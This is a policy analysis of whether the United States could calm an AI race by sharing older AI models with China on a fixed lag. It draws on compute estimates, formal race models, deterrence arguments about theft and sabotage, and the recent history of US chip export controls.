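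Parrack (2026) estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. More chips allow a laboratory to run more experiments and more AI researchers at once, but not all research can be done in parallel. Parrack thinks a 3.5-fold advantage may make research only about 1.9 times as fast, which is close to what we would expect if speed grew with the square root of computing power. This speed estimate assumes that both sides have equally capable models.

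On those figures the follower's speed would be $r = 1/1.9 \approx 0.53$. Six months after receiving a 12-month-old model, a follower that relied on its own research would be $12 + 6 \times 0.47 \approx 14.8$ months behind. The next delivery would bring it back to about 12. At equal speeds the gap would stay at 12 months, and at $r = 1.5$, a plausible figure for Cursor's work on programming, the gap would shrink to nine months.

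The record suggests that $r$ has been close to 1. Epoch AI's estimate of how far open models trail closed ones rose only from three months to four over about three years, even though the companies behind the open models had fewer chips. They presumably made up the difference by copying the leaders' advances and avoiding their dead ends. Repeating a result is easier than finding it first, so a follower can be fast while it is catching up and slow down as it nears the front.

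Having a better model now helps the leader do research faster. METR's team attributed most of Anthropic's recent speed-up to AI assistance, and a follower whose researchers used a year-old model would have had much less of that help. If AI assistance becomes the main source of progress, the follower's $r$ will fall. Sharing would then help most with a short lag, since a three-month-old model would give the follower's researchers nearly as much help as the leader's get.

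### Chips as the limit

A follower needs chips to improve a shared model, to generate data with it and to run it as a researcher. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, Epoch AI, November 2026) estimates the computing power of one of China's largest AI datacentres. Huawei, China's biggest maker of AI chips, built it in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye used satellite images of the cooling equipment on the roofs to work out how much power the computers inside could use. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips filled the buildings.

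The estimate is about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together these equal about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the usual unit of comparison, or roughly 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest datacentre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

The difference in computing power matters more for a recipient than a difference of a few months in models. A training job that took one month on all of Colossus 2 would take about 14 on Horinger, even if it ran equally well on Huawei's chips. By then a leader with a 12-month lag would have delivered a newer model, so the follower might as well have waited. Cottier and Bye's 90 percent range for Horinger's size, 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, implies about 8 to 32 months. A follower could shorten the job by splitting it across several sites, but that would leave fewer chips for everything else.

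Horinger has only part of China's computing capacity. The site had used only about 11 percent of the 910C chips that Huawei had sold, and Interconnects expected in 2025 that leading Chinese models would keep relying on Nvidia and other Western chips for training. Dan Wang, writing in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, estimates that the United States has about seven times China's total computing capacity, somewhat below Parrack's figure of nine. But Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger, and the biggest training runs are easier on one large site than on many small ones.

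China is unlikely to close this gap soon by making more chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will have the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028, still far fewer than Colossus 2 has now. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. The main constraint is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips fast enough to keep them busy. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would still be about 11 percent of Nvidia's. A change in American export policy would affect the gap much faster.

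Moving a model from one maker's chips to another's also takes work. Cursor wrote its training code only for Nvidia's latest chips. It found that using a faster but less exact way of dividing numbers in one part of the calculation made training fail after about a hundred steps. Engineers who adapted an American model to Huawei's chips would probably run into many such problems, and each would add to $d$.

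Parrack argues that America's real advantage is computing power and that its lead of a few months in research matters much less. With equal models, the United States could still run about nine times as many AI workers as China, including several defenders against every attacker. Parrack concludes that America could safely slow down. A leader with that advantage in chips could also hand over old models and remain far ahead, so sharing would harm it less than critics fear. But a follower that understood this would be less reassured by receiving the models.

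### When the lag shrinks, holds or grows

The outcome depends on the follower's speed and on whether the shared model beats the one it already has:

| Situation | Effect on the follower's lag |
|---|---|
| The shared model stays weaker than the follower's own, even after further training | None |
| It is stronger, and the follower improves it faster than the leader advances ($r > 1$) | Shrinks below the agreed lag |
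| It is stronger, and the two move at the same speed ($r = 1$) | Holds at the agreed lag |
| It is stronger, and the follower is slower ($r < 1$) | Grows between deliveries and drops back at each one |

With an unaided lag of six months and a 12-month offer, the follower is in the first row. Even at $r = 1.5$, it would need a year's work on the shared model to match its own models, which would keep improving in the meantime. A four-month offer would put it in one of the other rows from the first delivery.

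Even a steady lag can hide a widening gap in capability. After the follower's work, the capability ratio is

$$R = \frac{2^{(L+d)/T}}{u}.$$

With $L = 12$ and an instant 50 percent improvement, the ratio is about 3 if capability doubles every 5.5 months and about 43 if it doubles every two months.

The two sides would have to measure $r$ to find out which row applies. Every month, testers could run the follower's best model built from each delivery on private tasks, then look up when the leader's best model first had the same score. If the follower's model in March matched the leader's from nine months earlier, and its model in April matched the leader's from eight months earlier, its lag would have shrunk by a month and $r$ would be about 2. The tests would need to cover many skills, because a follower like Cursor could improve a lot at one skill and not at all at others.

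That would not show whether sharing had caused the gain. The testers would also need to track the models the follower had trained without American weights. If those improved just as fast, the shared models were adding nothing. Records of how many chips each project used would help explain the difference, since a follower that improved quickly because it had bought more chips would have done so without the shared models. As with a cap on the capability gap, inspectors would need access to both sides' unpublished models.

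## Whether a guaranteed second place weakens the motive to race or steal

A follower that receives the leader's older models can hold back and rely on the deliveries. It can also spend heavily and cut corners to overtake the leader, steal the leader's newest models, or sabotage the leader's AI projects to slow them down. It could combine these, for example by accepting old models while its spies go after new ones. An offer of older models can change this choice only by making second place more bearable, and that depends on what the follower loses by being behind.

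### How rewards depend on the gap

The rewards from AI might shrink gradually as a country falls further behind. A country six months behind the leader would then get somewhat less growth and military power, and a country two years behind would get much less. Or the first country to cross some threshold, such as AI that can do all AI research by itself, might get nearly all of the rewards.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, two countries divide a prize of 100 points. Under smooth rewards, each country gets 50 points if they are level, and each month of gap moves two points from the follower to the leader. A follower that holds back will end up 24 months behind. If it races, it has a 20 percent chance of finishing six months ahead and an 80 percent chance of finishing 18 months behind. The leader then promises that the follower will never be more than six months behind, whatever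 it does.

| Follower's expected points | Smooth rewards | Winner takes all |
|---|---|---|
| No offer, holds back | 2 | 0 |
| No offer, races | 23.6 | 20 |
| Six-month promise, holds back | 38 | 0 |
| Six-month promise, races | 42.8 | 20 |

Under smooth rewards, the promise cuts the gain from racing from 21.6 points to 4.8. If the follower loses 10 points to spending and accidents when it races, the promise would lead it to hold back instead of racing. Some gain from racing remains because the promise also protects a follower that races and fails. If the leader could detect racing and stopped deliveries in response, racing would be worth only 23.6 points, against 38 for holding back. A conditional promise therefore gives the follower more reason to hold back than an unconditional one.

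If the winner takes all, a guaranteed second place does not weaken the motive to race or steal, because the follower gets nothing whether it is six months or two years behind.

The offer can still have value if there is a threshold, because the leader may need some time, $W$ months, after completing a decisive model to turn it into a lasting advantage, for example by finding a way to disarm its rival's nuclear forces. If the lag is shorter than $W$ and the leader keeps delivering, the follower receives the same model before the advantage is permanent. The follower would still need enough chips to use the model in time.

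Some researchers think $W$ is long, or that a lasting advantage may never come. In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), James Fearon argues that very advanced AI won't let one nuclear power safely attack another. The attacker would have to find every missile and submarine on the first try, with no realistic way to rehearse, while the defender could use decoys or move its weapons at random. In another chapter, Karl Mueller assumes that armies and economies would need more than a few years to absorb artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats people at most mental work. If Mueller is right, a country with a 12-month lag would receive the leader's model before the leader had finished absorbing it. Mueller also expected AGI no earlier than the 2030s, which now looks late to many forecasters,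 but a country could get AGI early and still be slow to use it.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) gives a different reason to think first place is worth less than racers assume, which is that leads disappear too quickly. According to figures it cites, the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. Those figures predate the recent speed-up, and a lead of a few months could still be decisive if the threshold were crossed during it.

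The follower's leaders will act on what they believe the rewards to be, even if they are wrong. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that countries may become quick to attack in a crisis because they fear a disarming first strike, even if the fear is unjustified. They quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A leading country that talks like this while offering its rival a permanent second place gives the rival a reason to refuse. Mueller advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its army, but notes that the companies building AGI have good commercial reasons to exaggerate.

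### What the race models imply

Formal models of AI races make these assumptions explicit. None covers lagged sharing exactly, and their results are about imaginary players, but they show which features of a race would make an offer to share models help or backfire.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$ and chooses a safety level $s$, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ is the enmity between teams. If $e = 1$, a rival's success is as bad to a team as a disaster.

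Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below $s - \Delta$. Winning that way is worth about $s - \Delta$ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth $s(1 - e)$. The follower therefore gives up the race if $s(1-e) \ge s - \Delta$, and the safest choice that still lets the leader win is

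$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e},$$

or complete safety if $\Delta$ is larger than $e$.

A narrower gap makes the race more dangerous. With enmity of 0.8 and a gap of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Halving the gap to 0.2 raises the chance of disaster to 75 percent. This is a serious problem for lagged sharing, because sharing narrows the gap whenever the shared model is better than what the follower already has.

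But the offer might also reduce enmity, which in this model measures how much a team minds losing. A loser that expects to receive the winner's model in a few months should mind less. If enmity also halved, to 0.4, the chance of disaster would return to 50 percent. So a binding offer makes the race safer only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the gap. Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technologies or discoveries among the ways to reduce enmity, but don't estimate how much it would help. An offer that serves only as insurance is safer in this model, because it may reduce enmity today without reducing the gap until the follower falls further behind.

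The most surprising result in "Racing to the Precipice" is that knowing teams' capabilities can make disaster more likely. With two teams, maximum enmity and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent if nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, and 67 percent if everybody knows everything. A cap on the capability gap would require inspectors to test both sides' best models, which would produce this knowledge.

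*The IAEA Solution* gives two reasons to doubt that the result applies to AI. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the race happens only once, so teams can't use information to catch and punish cheats as countries in a long competition can. They also assume that teams know what it takes to win and that a slightly higher score guarantees the whole prize, but nobody yet knows exactly what it would take to build transformative AI.

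*The IAEA Solution* models a race in which the leader can share its discoveries, and it combines smooth rewards with a threshold. Two states start $G$ discoveries apart. In each period, a state can give up 1 unit of payoff to do research, which may produce a discovery. Each discovery is worth $\alpha$ per period. The states split that value if both have the discovery, and the leader keeps all of it otherwise. Any discovery may also be transformative AI, which ends the race. The winner then gains $\tau$ in every later period, and the loser loses $\kappa$. Research sometimes causes accidents that hurt both states.

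Under the bargain, the follower stops its own research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap stays at $G$. If the leader fails to share, or the follower does any research, the bargain ends for good and both may race. The follower learns as quickly on average as it would by itself, without paying for research or causing accidents. In exchange, it gives up any chance of reaching transformative AI first.

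In one worked case, a discovery is worth 0.9 per period, accidents from one state's research cost each state an average of 0.25 per period, and the difference between winning and losing is worth 5 per period ($\tau = 1$, $\kappa = 4$). The outcome depends on the starting gap:

| Starting gap | Follower | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | Refuses, since it might well overtake the leader | Accepts |
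| 2 discoveries | Accepts | Accepts |
| 3 or more | Accepts | Refuses, since the follower is unlikely to catch up |

The leader earns 0.9 per period from a discovery it withholds and 0.45 from one it shares, but withholding sends the follower back to research, which causes accidents that reduce the leader's payoff by 0.25. Withholding therefore gains the leader roughly 0.2 per period while the race lasts, far less than the 5 per period it would lose for ever if the follower won. The leader shares as long as the follower has a reasonable chance of winning, and refuses once the follower is three discoveries behind because that chance is then too small.

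Higher stakes can make a sharing agreement easier to reach. If the harm from losing is 1 instead of 4, the leader refuses to share at every capability gap because it has less to fear from a race. But if the follower's accidents harm the leader more than withholding would benefit it, the leader keeps sharing however far ahead it gets.

Unlike most versions of lagged sharing, the bargain requires the follower to stop pursuing the most advanced AI. If the United States gave China last year's models and asked for nothing in return, the result would be closer to the unconditional promise in the 100-point example. Under the bargain, the Chinese government would have to agree to stop its leading laboratories from competing at the frontier. That is a lot to ask of a country that trails by only six to eight months, and in the worked case a follower that close refuses.

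In one extension of the model, the follower can't see whether the leader has made a discovery, so the leader hands one over on a fixed schedule, every $K$ periods. This still works for some parameter values, mainly when transformative AI is unlikely to arrive soon. The draft also suggests that a real agreement could cover all research up to a certain date, which is close to lagged sharing.

In the other extension, the follower can do research in secret. If the research succeeds, the follower may win the race, and if it fails, deliveries still keep the follower from falling further behind than it was at the start. The guarantee therefore makes cheating less risky here too. Cheating isn't worthwhile if accidents are likely or severe, or if transformative AI is a long way off. Anyone who expects AI to take over AI research in 2027 should therefore expect a follower to be tempted to cheat.

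*The IAEA Solution* uses the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as its real-world example. The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed on a treaty that only banned the spread of nuclear weapons. Other countries, several of which could have built a bomb within a decade, objected that it permanently divided the world into countries with nuclear weapons and countries without them. The final text of 1968 also promised them help with civilian nuclear technology. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could build them.

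The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is encouraging evidence that countries will accept second place, but reactors are useful to a country with no bomb, while a year-old AI model is an earlier version of what the follower wants. Inspectors can also tell civilian nuclear programs from weapons programs fairly well. Many countries that gave up nuclear weapons had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them, and China has no such ally against the United States. Scholars also disagree about whether the treaty was a trade of technology for restraint.

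**A race that ends when the rivals are level.** *The IAEA Solution* assumes that research is expensive, so a follower that holds back saves money. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* makes the opposite assumption, and its follower never settles for second place. In this model, each of two firms chooses a speed of development between 0 and 1, and society's ability to manage AI safely improves at a fixed, slower speed. Once the better of the two firms' models is ahead of what society can manage, a disaster that ends both firms' profits becomes possible. Until then, firm $i$ earns profits at the rate

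$$\pi_i = e^{\alpha A_i - \beta A_j},$$

where $A_i$ is its own capability, $A_j$ is its rival's, and $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$.

Under this formula, a follower that trails by a fixed gap $G$ earns $e^{-\alpha G}$ times what it would earn if level with the leader. With the paper's usual value of $\alpha = 2$, the follower loses about 18 percent of its profits at a gap of 0.1 and 86 percent at a gap of 1, so a bounded gap is worth a lot to it. But in the paper's cooperative outcome, a firm that is behind still develops at full speed until it draws level. The leader may slow down and wait, and the two firms then keep to a safe pace together. Development costs nothing in the paper's model, so slowing down would save the follower no money and would give the leader less reason to wait.

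The race model doesn't include sharing, so it doesn't rule out that a follower would accept a permanent gap. It does suggest that sharing AI models could calm a race by helping rivals catch up completely, which a fixed lag is designed to prevent.

Whether a follower would save anything in practice by holding back depends on how it sees its own AI industry. China's government might see the billions its laboratories spend as waste if the US would supply older models anyway, or as the price of not depending on the US. The closest real test so far is the sale of older American AI chips to China.

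*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models firms that rush to deploy AGI because the winner takes nearly everything, even though all of them would share in a catastrophe. In the model, enough prize-sharing removes the rush, for example through clauses that oblige the winner to give away part of its profits. Verifying what rivals are researching slows the race during development, but the race becomes unstable near the finish, where prize-sharing helps. Access to old models is a weak form of prize-sharing because the winner keeps everything it earns during the lag.

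### The remaining motive to steal

Sharing removes the reason to steal old weights, because rivals will soon receive them anyway. It could also let the leader concentrate its security on the few models that are still secret, and the newest of these would still be worth stealing.

A follower that steals a model on the day it is deployed gets it early by the promised lag or the unaided lag, whichever is shorter. If the unaided lag is six months, an offer to share the model after 12 months leaves the value of theft unchanged, while an offer to share it after three months would cut the thief's head start from six months to three.

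The value of those months depends on how fast the leader is progressing. At a doubling time of 5.5 months, stealing a model six months early gives the follower one about 2.1 times as capable as it would otherwise have, and stealing it three months early gives it one 1.5 times as capable. If the doubling time fell to two months, stealing a model three months early would give the follower one 2.8 times as capable. The follower would then have more reason to steal under a generous offer than it has today with no offer.

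Unreleased models strengthen the remaining motive to steal. If the leader finishes a model four months before deploying it and shares it three months after deployment, a follower that steals it right after training gets it seven months early. Even if the leader shared it at deployment, theft would still give the follower a four-month head start. A follower that steals from the leader's internal servers may also learn the training methods, which sharing only the weights would not provide.

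A follower might accept second place and steal anyway. Mueller suggests that China could pursue a "fast follower" strategy, letting the Americans reach AGI first, believing it could use the technology better, and making it a priority to collect the results of American research through espionage. Such a government would welcome a schedule of free models, and its spies could then concentrate on whatever the schedule left out.

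The leader could make deliveries conditional on an end to theft. The threat of stopping deliveries deters theft only if their value, multiplied by the chance of being caught, exceeds the value of the stolen models. The threat has no force if the follower has already matched the models on offer. Mueller points out that retaliatory threats have little effect on an attacker who expects to stay hidden, and the same applies to a skilled spy.

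Sharing old weights could even make theft easier. Some of the year-old models in an offer would be skilled at breaking into networks, and the follower could use them against the leader's laboratories without the leader seeing the requests. Mueller notes the general tension that sharing technology may reduce a rival's suspicion while increasing its ability to attack.

Rendall and colleagues mention the view that espionage would make any lead in AI short-lived. If so, a leader that shares its old models gives up little, but the offer also does little to restrain the follower, which would soon have had those models anyway.

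### How the leader might respond

Promising to share older models also reduces what the leader earns by being first, so it might slow down. But it might instead speed up to stay ahead.

The argument that sharing would slow the race is clearest when the lag is zero. One proposal would require each American laboratory to give researchers at rival laboratories access to any model its own researchers use. Suppose one laboratory has the best programming model and another has the best scientific data. At present, the first can use its programming model to speed up its own research, and may end up with the better scientific model despite its weaker data. If both can use the programming model, the laboratory with the better data builds the better scientific model, using a tool its rival paid for. Each laboratory would then prefer to let another pay for models that automate research. If they all wait,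 those models arrive later without a regulator ordering anyone to slow down.

There are good objections to this rule. Weaker laboratories would speed up once they got better tools, so progress might be faster for a while, and a slowdown is harder to negotiate among many strong laboratories than among a few. Companies would also still have a reason to improve programming models, which earn a lot of money from ordinary customers. A laboratory could technically comply while charging rivals absurd prices or serving them a weaker version. If the rule bound only American companies, Chinese ones could keep automating their research and might also narrow the gap.

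A lag weakens the free-riding argument considerably. Suppose a model's commercial and research value halves every six months. A leader that shares the model after 12 months has already gained 75 percent of that value, compared with 29 percent after three months. With a 12-month lag, the leader has almost as much reason to build the next model as it has now. In practice it would lose even less, because rivals already match its models within that time. The offer would noticeably discourage investment only at short lags.

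When the sharing lag determines the gap, the leader also has a reason to develop faster, because its lead consists only of the progress it has made during the last $L$ months. With a six-month lag, a leader that pauses development for six months has no lead left, even if the follower does nothing. A shorter pause also reduces the lead by more than it would without the offer. Suppose the follower trails by six months unaided and works at 0.53 times the leader's speed, the figure derived earlier from the two countries' computing power. If the leader stops for four months to fix a safety problem, the follower gains about two months by its own efforts, and the lead is still nearly four months. Under a six-month sharing schedule, the lead would shrink to two months.

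A leader that pauses would therefore also want to suspend deliveries, just when its rival might be hoping for them. An agreement could allow this by not counting the pause toward the lag, provided inspectors could confirm the leader had stopped.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a leader can accept losing its lead during a pause if the follower will then pause too. In one example, the leader starts slightly ahead and exactly at the safe limit. If it slows down and its rival keeps racing even after catching up, the leader earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. If the rival slows down after catching up, slowing is better for both. The leader's decision therefore depends mostly on what it expects the follower to do after catching up, and an offer of old models gives no indication of that.

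A 12-month offer would probably not change the leader's pace much, while a binding offer of a few months could speed it up or slow it down. Nobody has measured either effect. The second race, to preserve a lead that keeps expiring, seems a more immediate danger than free-riding. The leader would feel that pressure each time it shared a model, but it could free-ride only if a competitor were good enough to rely on.

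### Sabotage as the alternative

A follower that can't catch up by research or theft can still try to slow the leader down. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that this threat could deter states from aggressive bids to dominate the world through AI, because rivals would respond with anything from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks or physical strikes on datacentres. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

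Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) against its critics. They argue that capable states would threaten sabotage anyway, because no superpower would accept a rival turning a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They think the right stabilising measures can turn this impulse into a reliable deterrent. Lagged sharing responds to the same fear of an unlimited lead, but it relies on the leader's promise to share older models rather than the follower's threat of sabotage.

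Mueller treats the choice to attack as a comparison with the status quo. Japan went to war in 1941 partly because its leaders thought that waiting would be worse, and a Chinese government facing a decisive loss in AI might reason the same way. An offer can make waiting look better. Let $p$ be the chance, in the follower's eyes, that the leader's project will leave it permanently dominated, $D$ the harm if that happens, $C$ the cost of sabotage, including retaliation, and $S$ the value of the future deliveries that the follower would lose. Sabotage looks worthwhile if

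$$pD > C + S.$$

Without an offer, $S$ is zero. In an invented example where $D$ is 100 and $C$ is 15, the follower attacks once it thinks domination is more than 15 percent likely. If an offer reduces $D$ to 60 and raises $S$ to 9, the threshold rises to 40 percent. The offer gives the follower a stake in the leader's datacentres, since wrecking them would also delay its own deliveries.

A guaranteed second place weakens the motive to race or steal only if the follower values the deliveries. If the follower trails by six months, an offer to share models after 12 months has an $S$ close to zero, except as insurance. And if the follower thinks the leader needs only three months to make its advantage permanent, a 12-month lag does nothing to reduce $D$, and sabotage is most tempting in that situation. A follower that doubts the leader will keep its promise would discount both effects further.

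The follower also has to judge $p$, which is difficult when the leader's strongest models are secret. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* raises this objection to MAIM, since a state can't sabotage a dangerous project in time if it doesn't know how far the project has got. Old models would give the follower some reliable information, because it could test them itself and check whether the leader's public claims had been true. This would be a real benefit if, as Sarah Kreps argues in Kreps and colleagues, the main source of danger is uncertainty about rivals rather than the technology itself. But the information would be a year old. A follower that projected the old trend forward would underestimate a leader whose progress had sped up, and a suspicious follower would assume the worst about the models it hadn't yet received.

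Sharing models that are good at hacking may also lower $C$ by making it easier for the follower to sabotage the leader's networks. The leader might respond by protecting its datacentres better, but *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on threats of missile strikes alone, which would be dangerously unstable. A reassuring offer would then be most valuable to both sides, although a leader that felt safe from everything short of missiles might see less need to make one.

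It is also possible that China doesn't want to sabotage American AI, since a fast follower would be destroying research it hoped to copy. Rendall and colleagues judge that China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. If so, an offer made now would mostly reward existing restraint, and its value would lie in keeping the Chinese government from changing its mind as the gap grows.

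According to Mueller, rewards work best when the benefits are continuous and depend on good behaviour. Regular deliveries of models fit that description better than a single large transfer, after which the follower would have no further benefits to lose. But the follower has no reason to give up its means of sabotage in return. It could accept every delivery and still threaten sabotage, which would also give the leader a reason to keep delivering.

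## What sales of older AI chips to China show

American policy on chip sales to China is the closest thing to a trial of lagged sharing with a rival. For years the US government let Chinese buyers have good chips but not the best ones. It dropped that approach in 2022 and returned to a version of it in 2025. Selling a chip is very different from sharing an AI model, but an offer to share models would involve the same two governments.

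### From a sliding scale to the largest possible lead

CNAS's *The Illusion of Controls* (2023) describes the older policy. American companies could generally export to China unless the product was meant for or likely to end up in military use, or would weaken the US advantage in advanced commercial technologies with military uses. Officials called this a "sliding scale" because the limit moved with the technology, so a chip that had been the best became safe to sell once American companies had a better one.

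Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, ended the policy in a speech in September 2022. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he said that the United States had previously tried to stay "only a couple of generations ahead" and that this no longer suited the times. For advanced logic and memory chips, the new aim was "as large of a lead as possible". In ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*, Kevin Wolf calls the speech a transformational document.

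Under a sliding scale, China can buy chips with capability $F(t-L)$, and its lag stays the same as American chips improve. The controls that followed in October 2022 set a fixed limit instead. If that limit is $C$, the ratio between the best American chip and the best one China may buy is

$$\frac{F(t)}{C},$$

which grows for as long as American chips improve. For example, if the best chips double in speed every two years, a limit that starts at half the best chip's speed is a quarter of it after two years and an eighth after four.

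Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, responded by designing weaker chips for China that fell just under the limit. Washington tightened the limit in October 2023, and Nvidia designed the H20 to fit the new one. So China kept receiving American chips after Sullivan's speech, but nobody had promised that those chips would keep pace with the frontier.

### The H20, the H200 and the "fourth best" chip

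The Trump administration halted H20 exports to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the reversal on CNBC that July. He said the United States would not sell China its best, second-best or third-best chip, but was comfortable selling the fourth. The purpose, he said, was to sell Chinese developers enough to get them "addicted" to American technology. Selling older chips can therefore serve a very different aim from calming an AI race.

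In December 2025, President Trump went further and said approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a chip Nvidia had sold in the West since 2024. The Commerce Department changed its rules in January 2026 to consider H200 applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. The government also collected a 25 percent tariff on the chips, which passed through the United States on their way to China.

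The two permissions allowed chips of very different capability. The table compares each chip with Nvidia's B200, using the company's published specifications. The B200 belongs to the Blackwell generation, which was Nvidia's leading product line on both dates. Calculating speed matters most for training a model, while memory bandwidth (how fast the chip can read its memory) often matters more for running one.

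| | H20, July 2025 | H200, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating speed (trillion 16-bit operations per second) | 148 | 990 |
| Share of the B200's speed | 7 percent | 44 percent |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Share of the B200's bandwidth | 50 percent | 60 percent |

The speed gap shrank from a factor of 15 to a factor of 2.3 in five months. Lutnick's ranking doesn't reflect this, since the "fourth best" chip could be nearly as good as the best or hardly usable. Nvidia made the H20 by cutting the calculating speed of an existing design, so it is closer to a deliberately weakened model than to a previous-generation one. The H200 is a better parallel to lagged sharing because Nvidia sold it as a leading product before surpassing it.

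The January rule, though, set another fixed ceiling, slightly above the H200, instead of restoring the sliding scale. The American chips China can buy will therefore fall further behind with each new generation unless Washington raises the ceiling. Nvidia announced that Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, would have a memory bandwidth of 22 terabytes per second, about 4.6 times the H200's. A follower that accepted access to the H200 as a guarantee of its relative position would have seen that position worsen within a year.

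### How the permission worked out

The Commerce Department approved exports of about 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, out of more than 3.4 million companies had asked to ship, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). That would have been a large transfer. The H200 matches the H100 in calculating speed, so 879,000 H200s would equal nearly eleven datacentres the size of Huawei's Horinger site.

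A Commerce Department official told Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports" of Nvidia's H200 chips to China so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The first deliveries to the internet companies ByteDance and Tencent followed in August, under import licences that Beijing issued case by case. The US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of those had to stay outside mainland China, as James (2026) explains in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

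On 17 November 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of these chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October but was no longer shipping them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that she did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

American policy was tightening again by then. A rule that took effect on 19 November restricts the use of advanced American chips in foreign datacentres that serve Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s. The rule makes it harder for Chinese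 companies to use chips that Beijing's import policy keeps out of the mainland. It also formally removes the Biden administration's export category for AI model weights.

The US government was divided over these controls. Axios reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that Trump had approved new curbs on Nvidia's sales to China three times and that Lutnick had stalled them. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the November rule, said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. Critics also objected to the recipients. About 31 percent of the approved chips were for Alibaba, Tencent and two other companies on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed companies.

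### Beijing's response

The Chinese government was the main obstacle to the sales. In the summer of 2025, soon after Washington allowed the H20 again, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip, and officials discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended that October. The Financial Times reported that some senior Chinese officials had found Lutnick's remarks insulting. A country that wants a rival to accept older technology would be wise to avoid boasting on television about keeping that rival permanently behind.

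Beijing treated the much better H200 similarly. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that about 600,000 of the chips were sitting in Hong Kong in early November because the government had not approved large-scale imports. Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales of $2.4 billion, which would cover only 80,000 chips at an assumed price of about $30,000 each. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the stockpile as sold, or Reuters' sources overestimated it.

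Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek in July that they could get permission to buy limited quantities of the chips for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, according to earlier reporting that AsiaOne cites. Officials wanted the companies to use Chinese processors first for running models. This was a sensible way to ration American chips, since it allowed them where Chinese chips were weakest and reserved the rest of the market for domestic suppliers.

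The companies themselves wanted far more. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered over 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card that export rules allow, with a total list price of more than $35 billion.

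Chinese companies wanted the best available chips immediately, while their government cared more about dependence on the United States. A "follower" is therefore several actors with different interests, and they could also split over models. If the US government sent old models to the Chinese government, Chinese officials could keep them from the country's laboratories to protect domestic developers, or give them only to the army. They would find an open-weight release much harder to hold back.

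### Whether older chips weakened the drive for self-sufficiency

A follower that can rely on receiving good technology may spend less on making its own. Lutnick's argument and part of the case for lagged sharing both depend on this.

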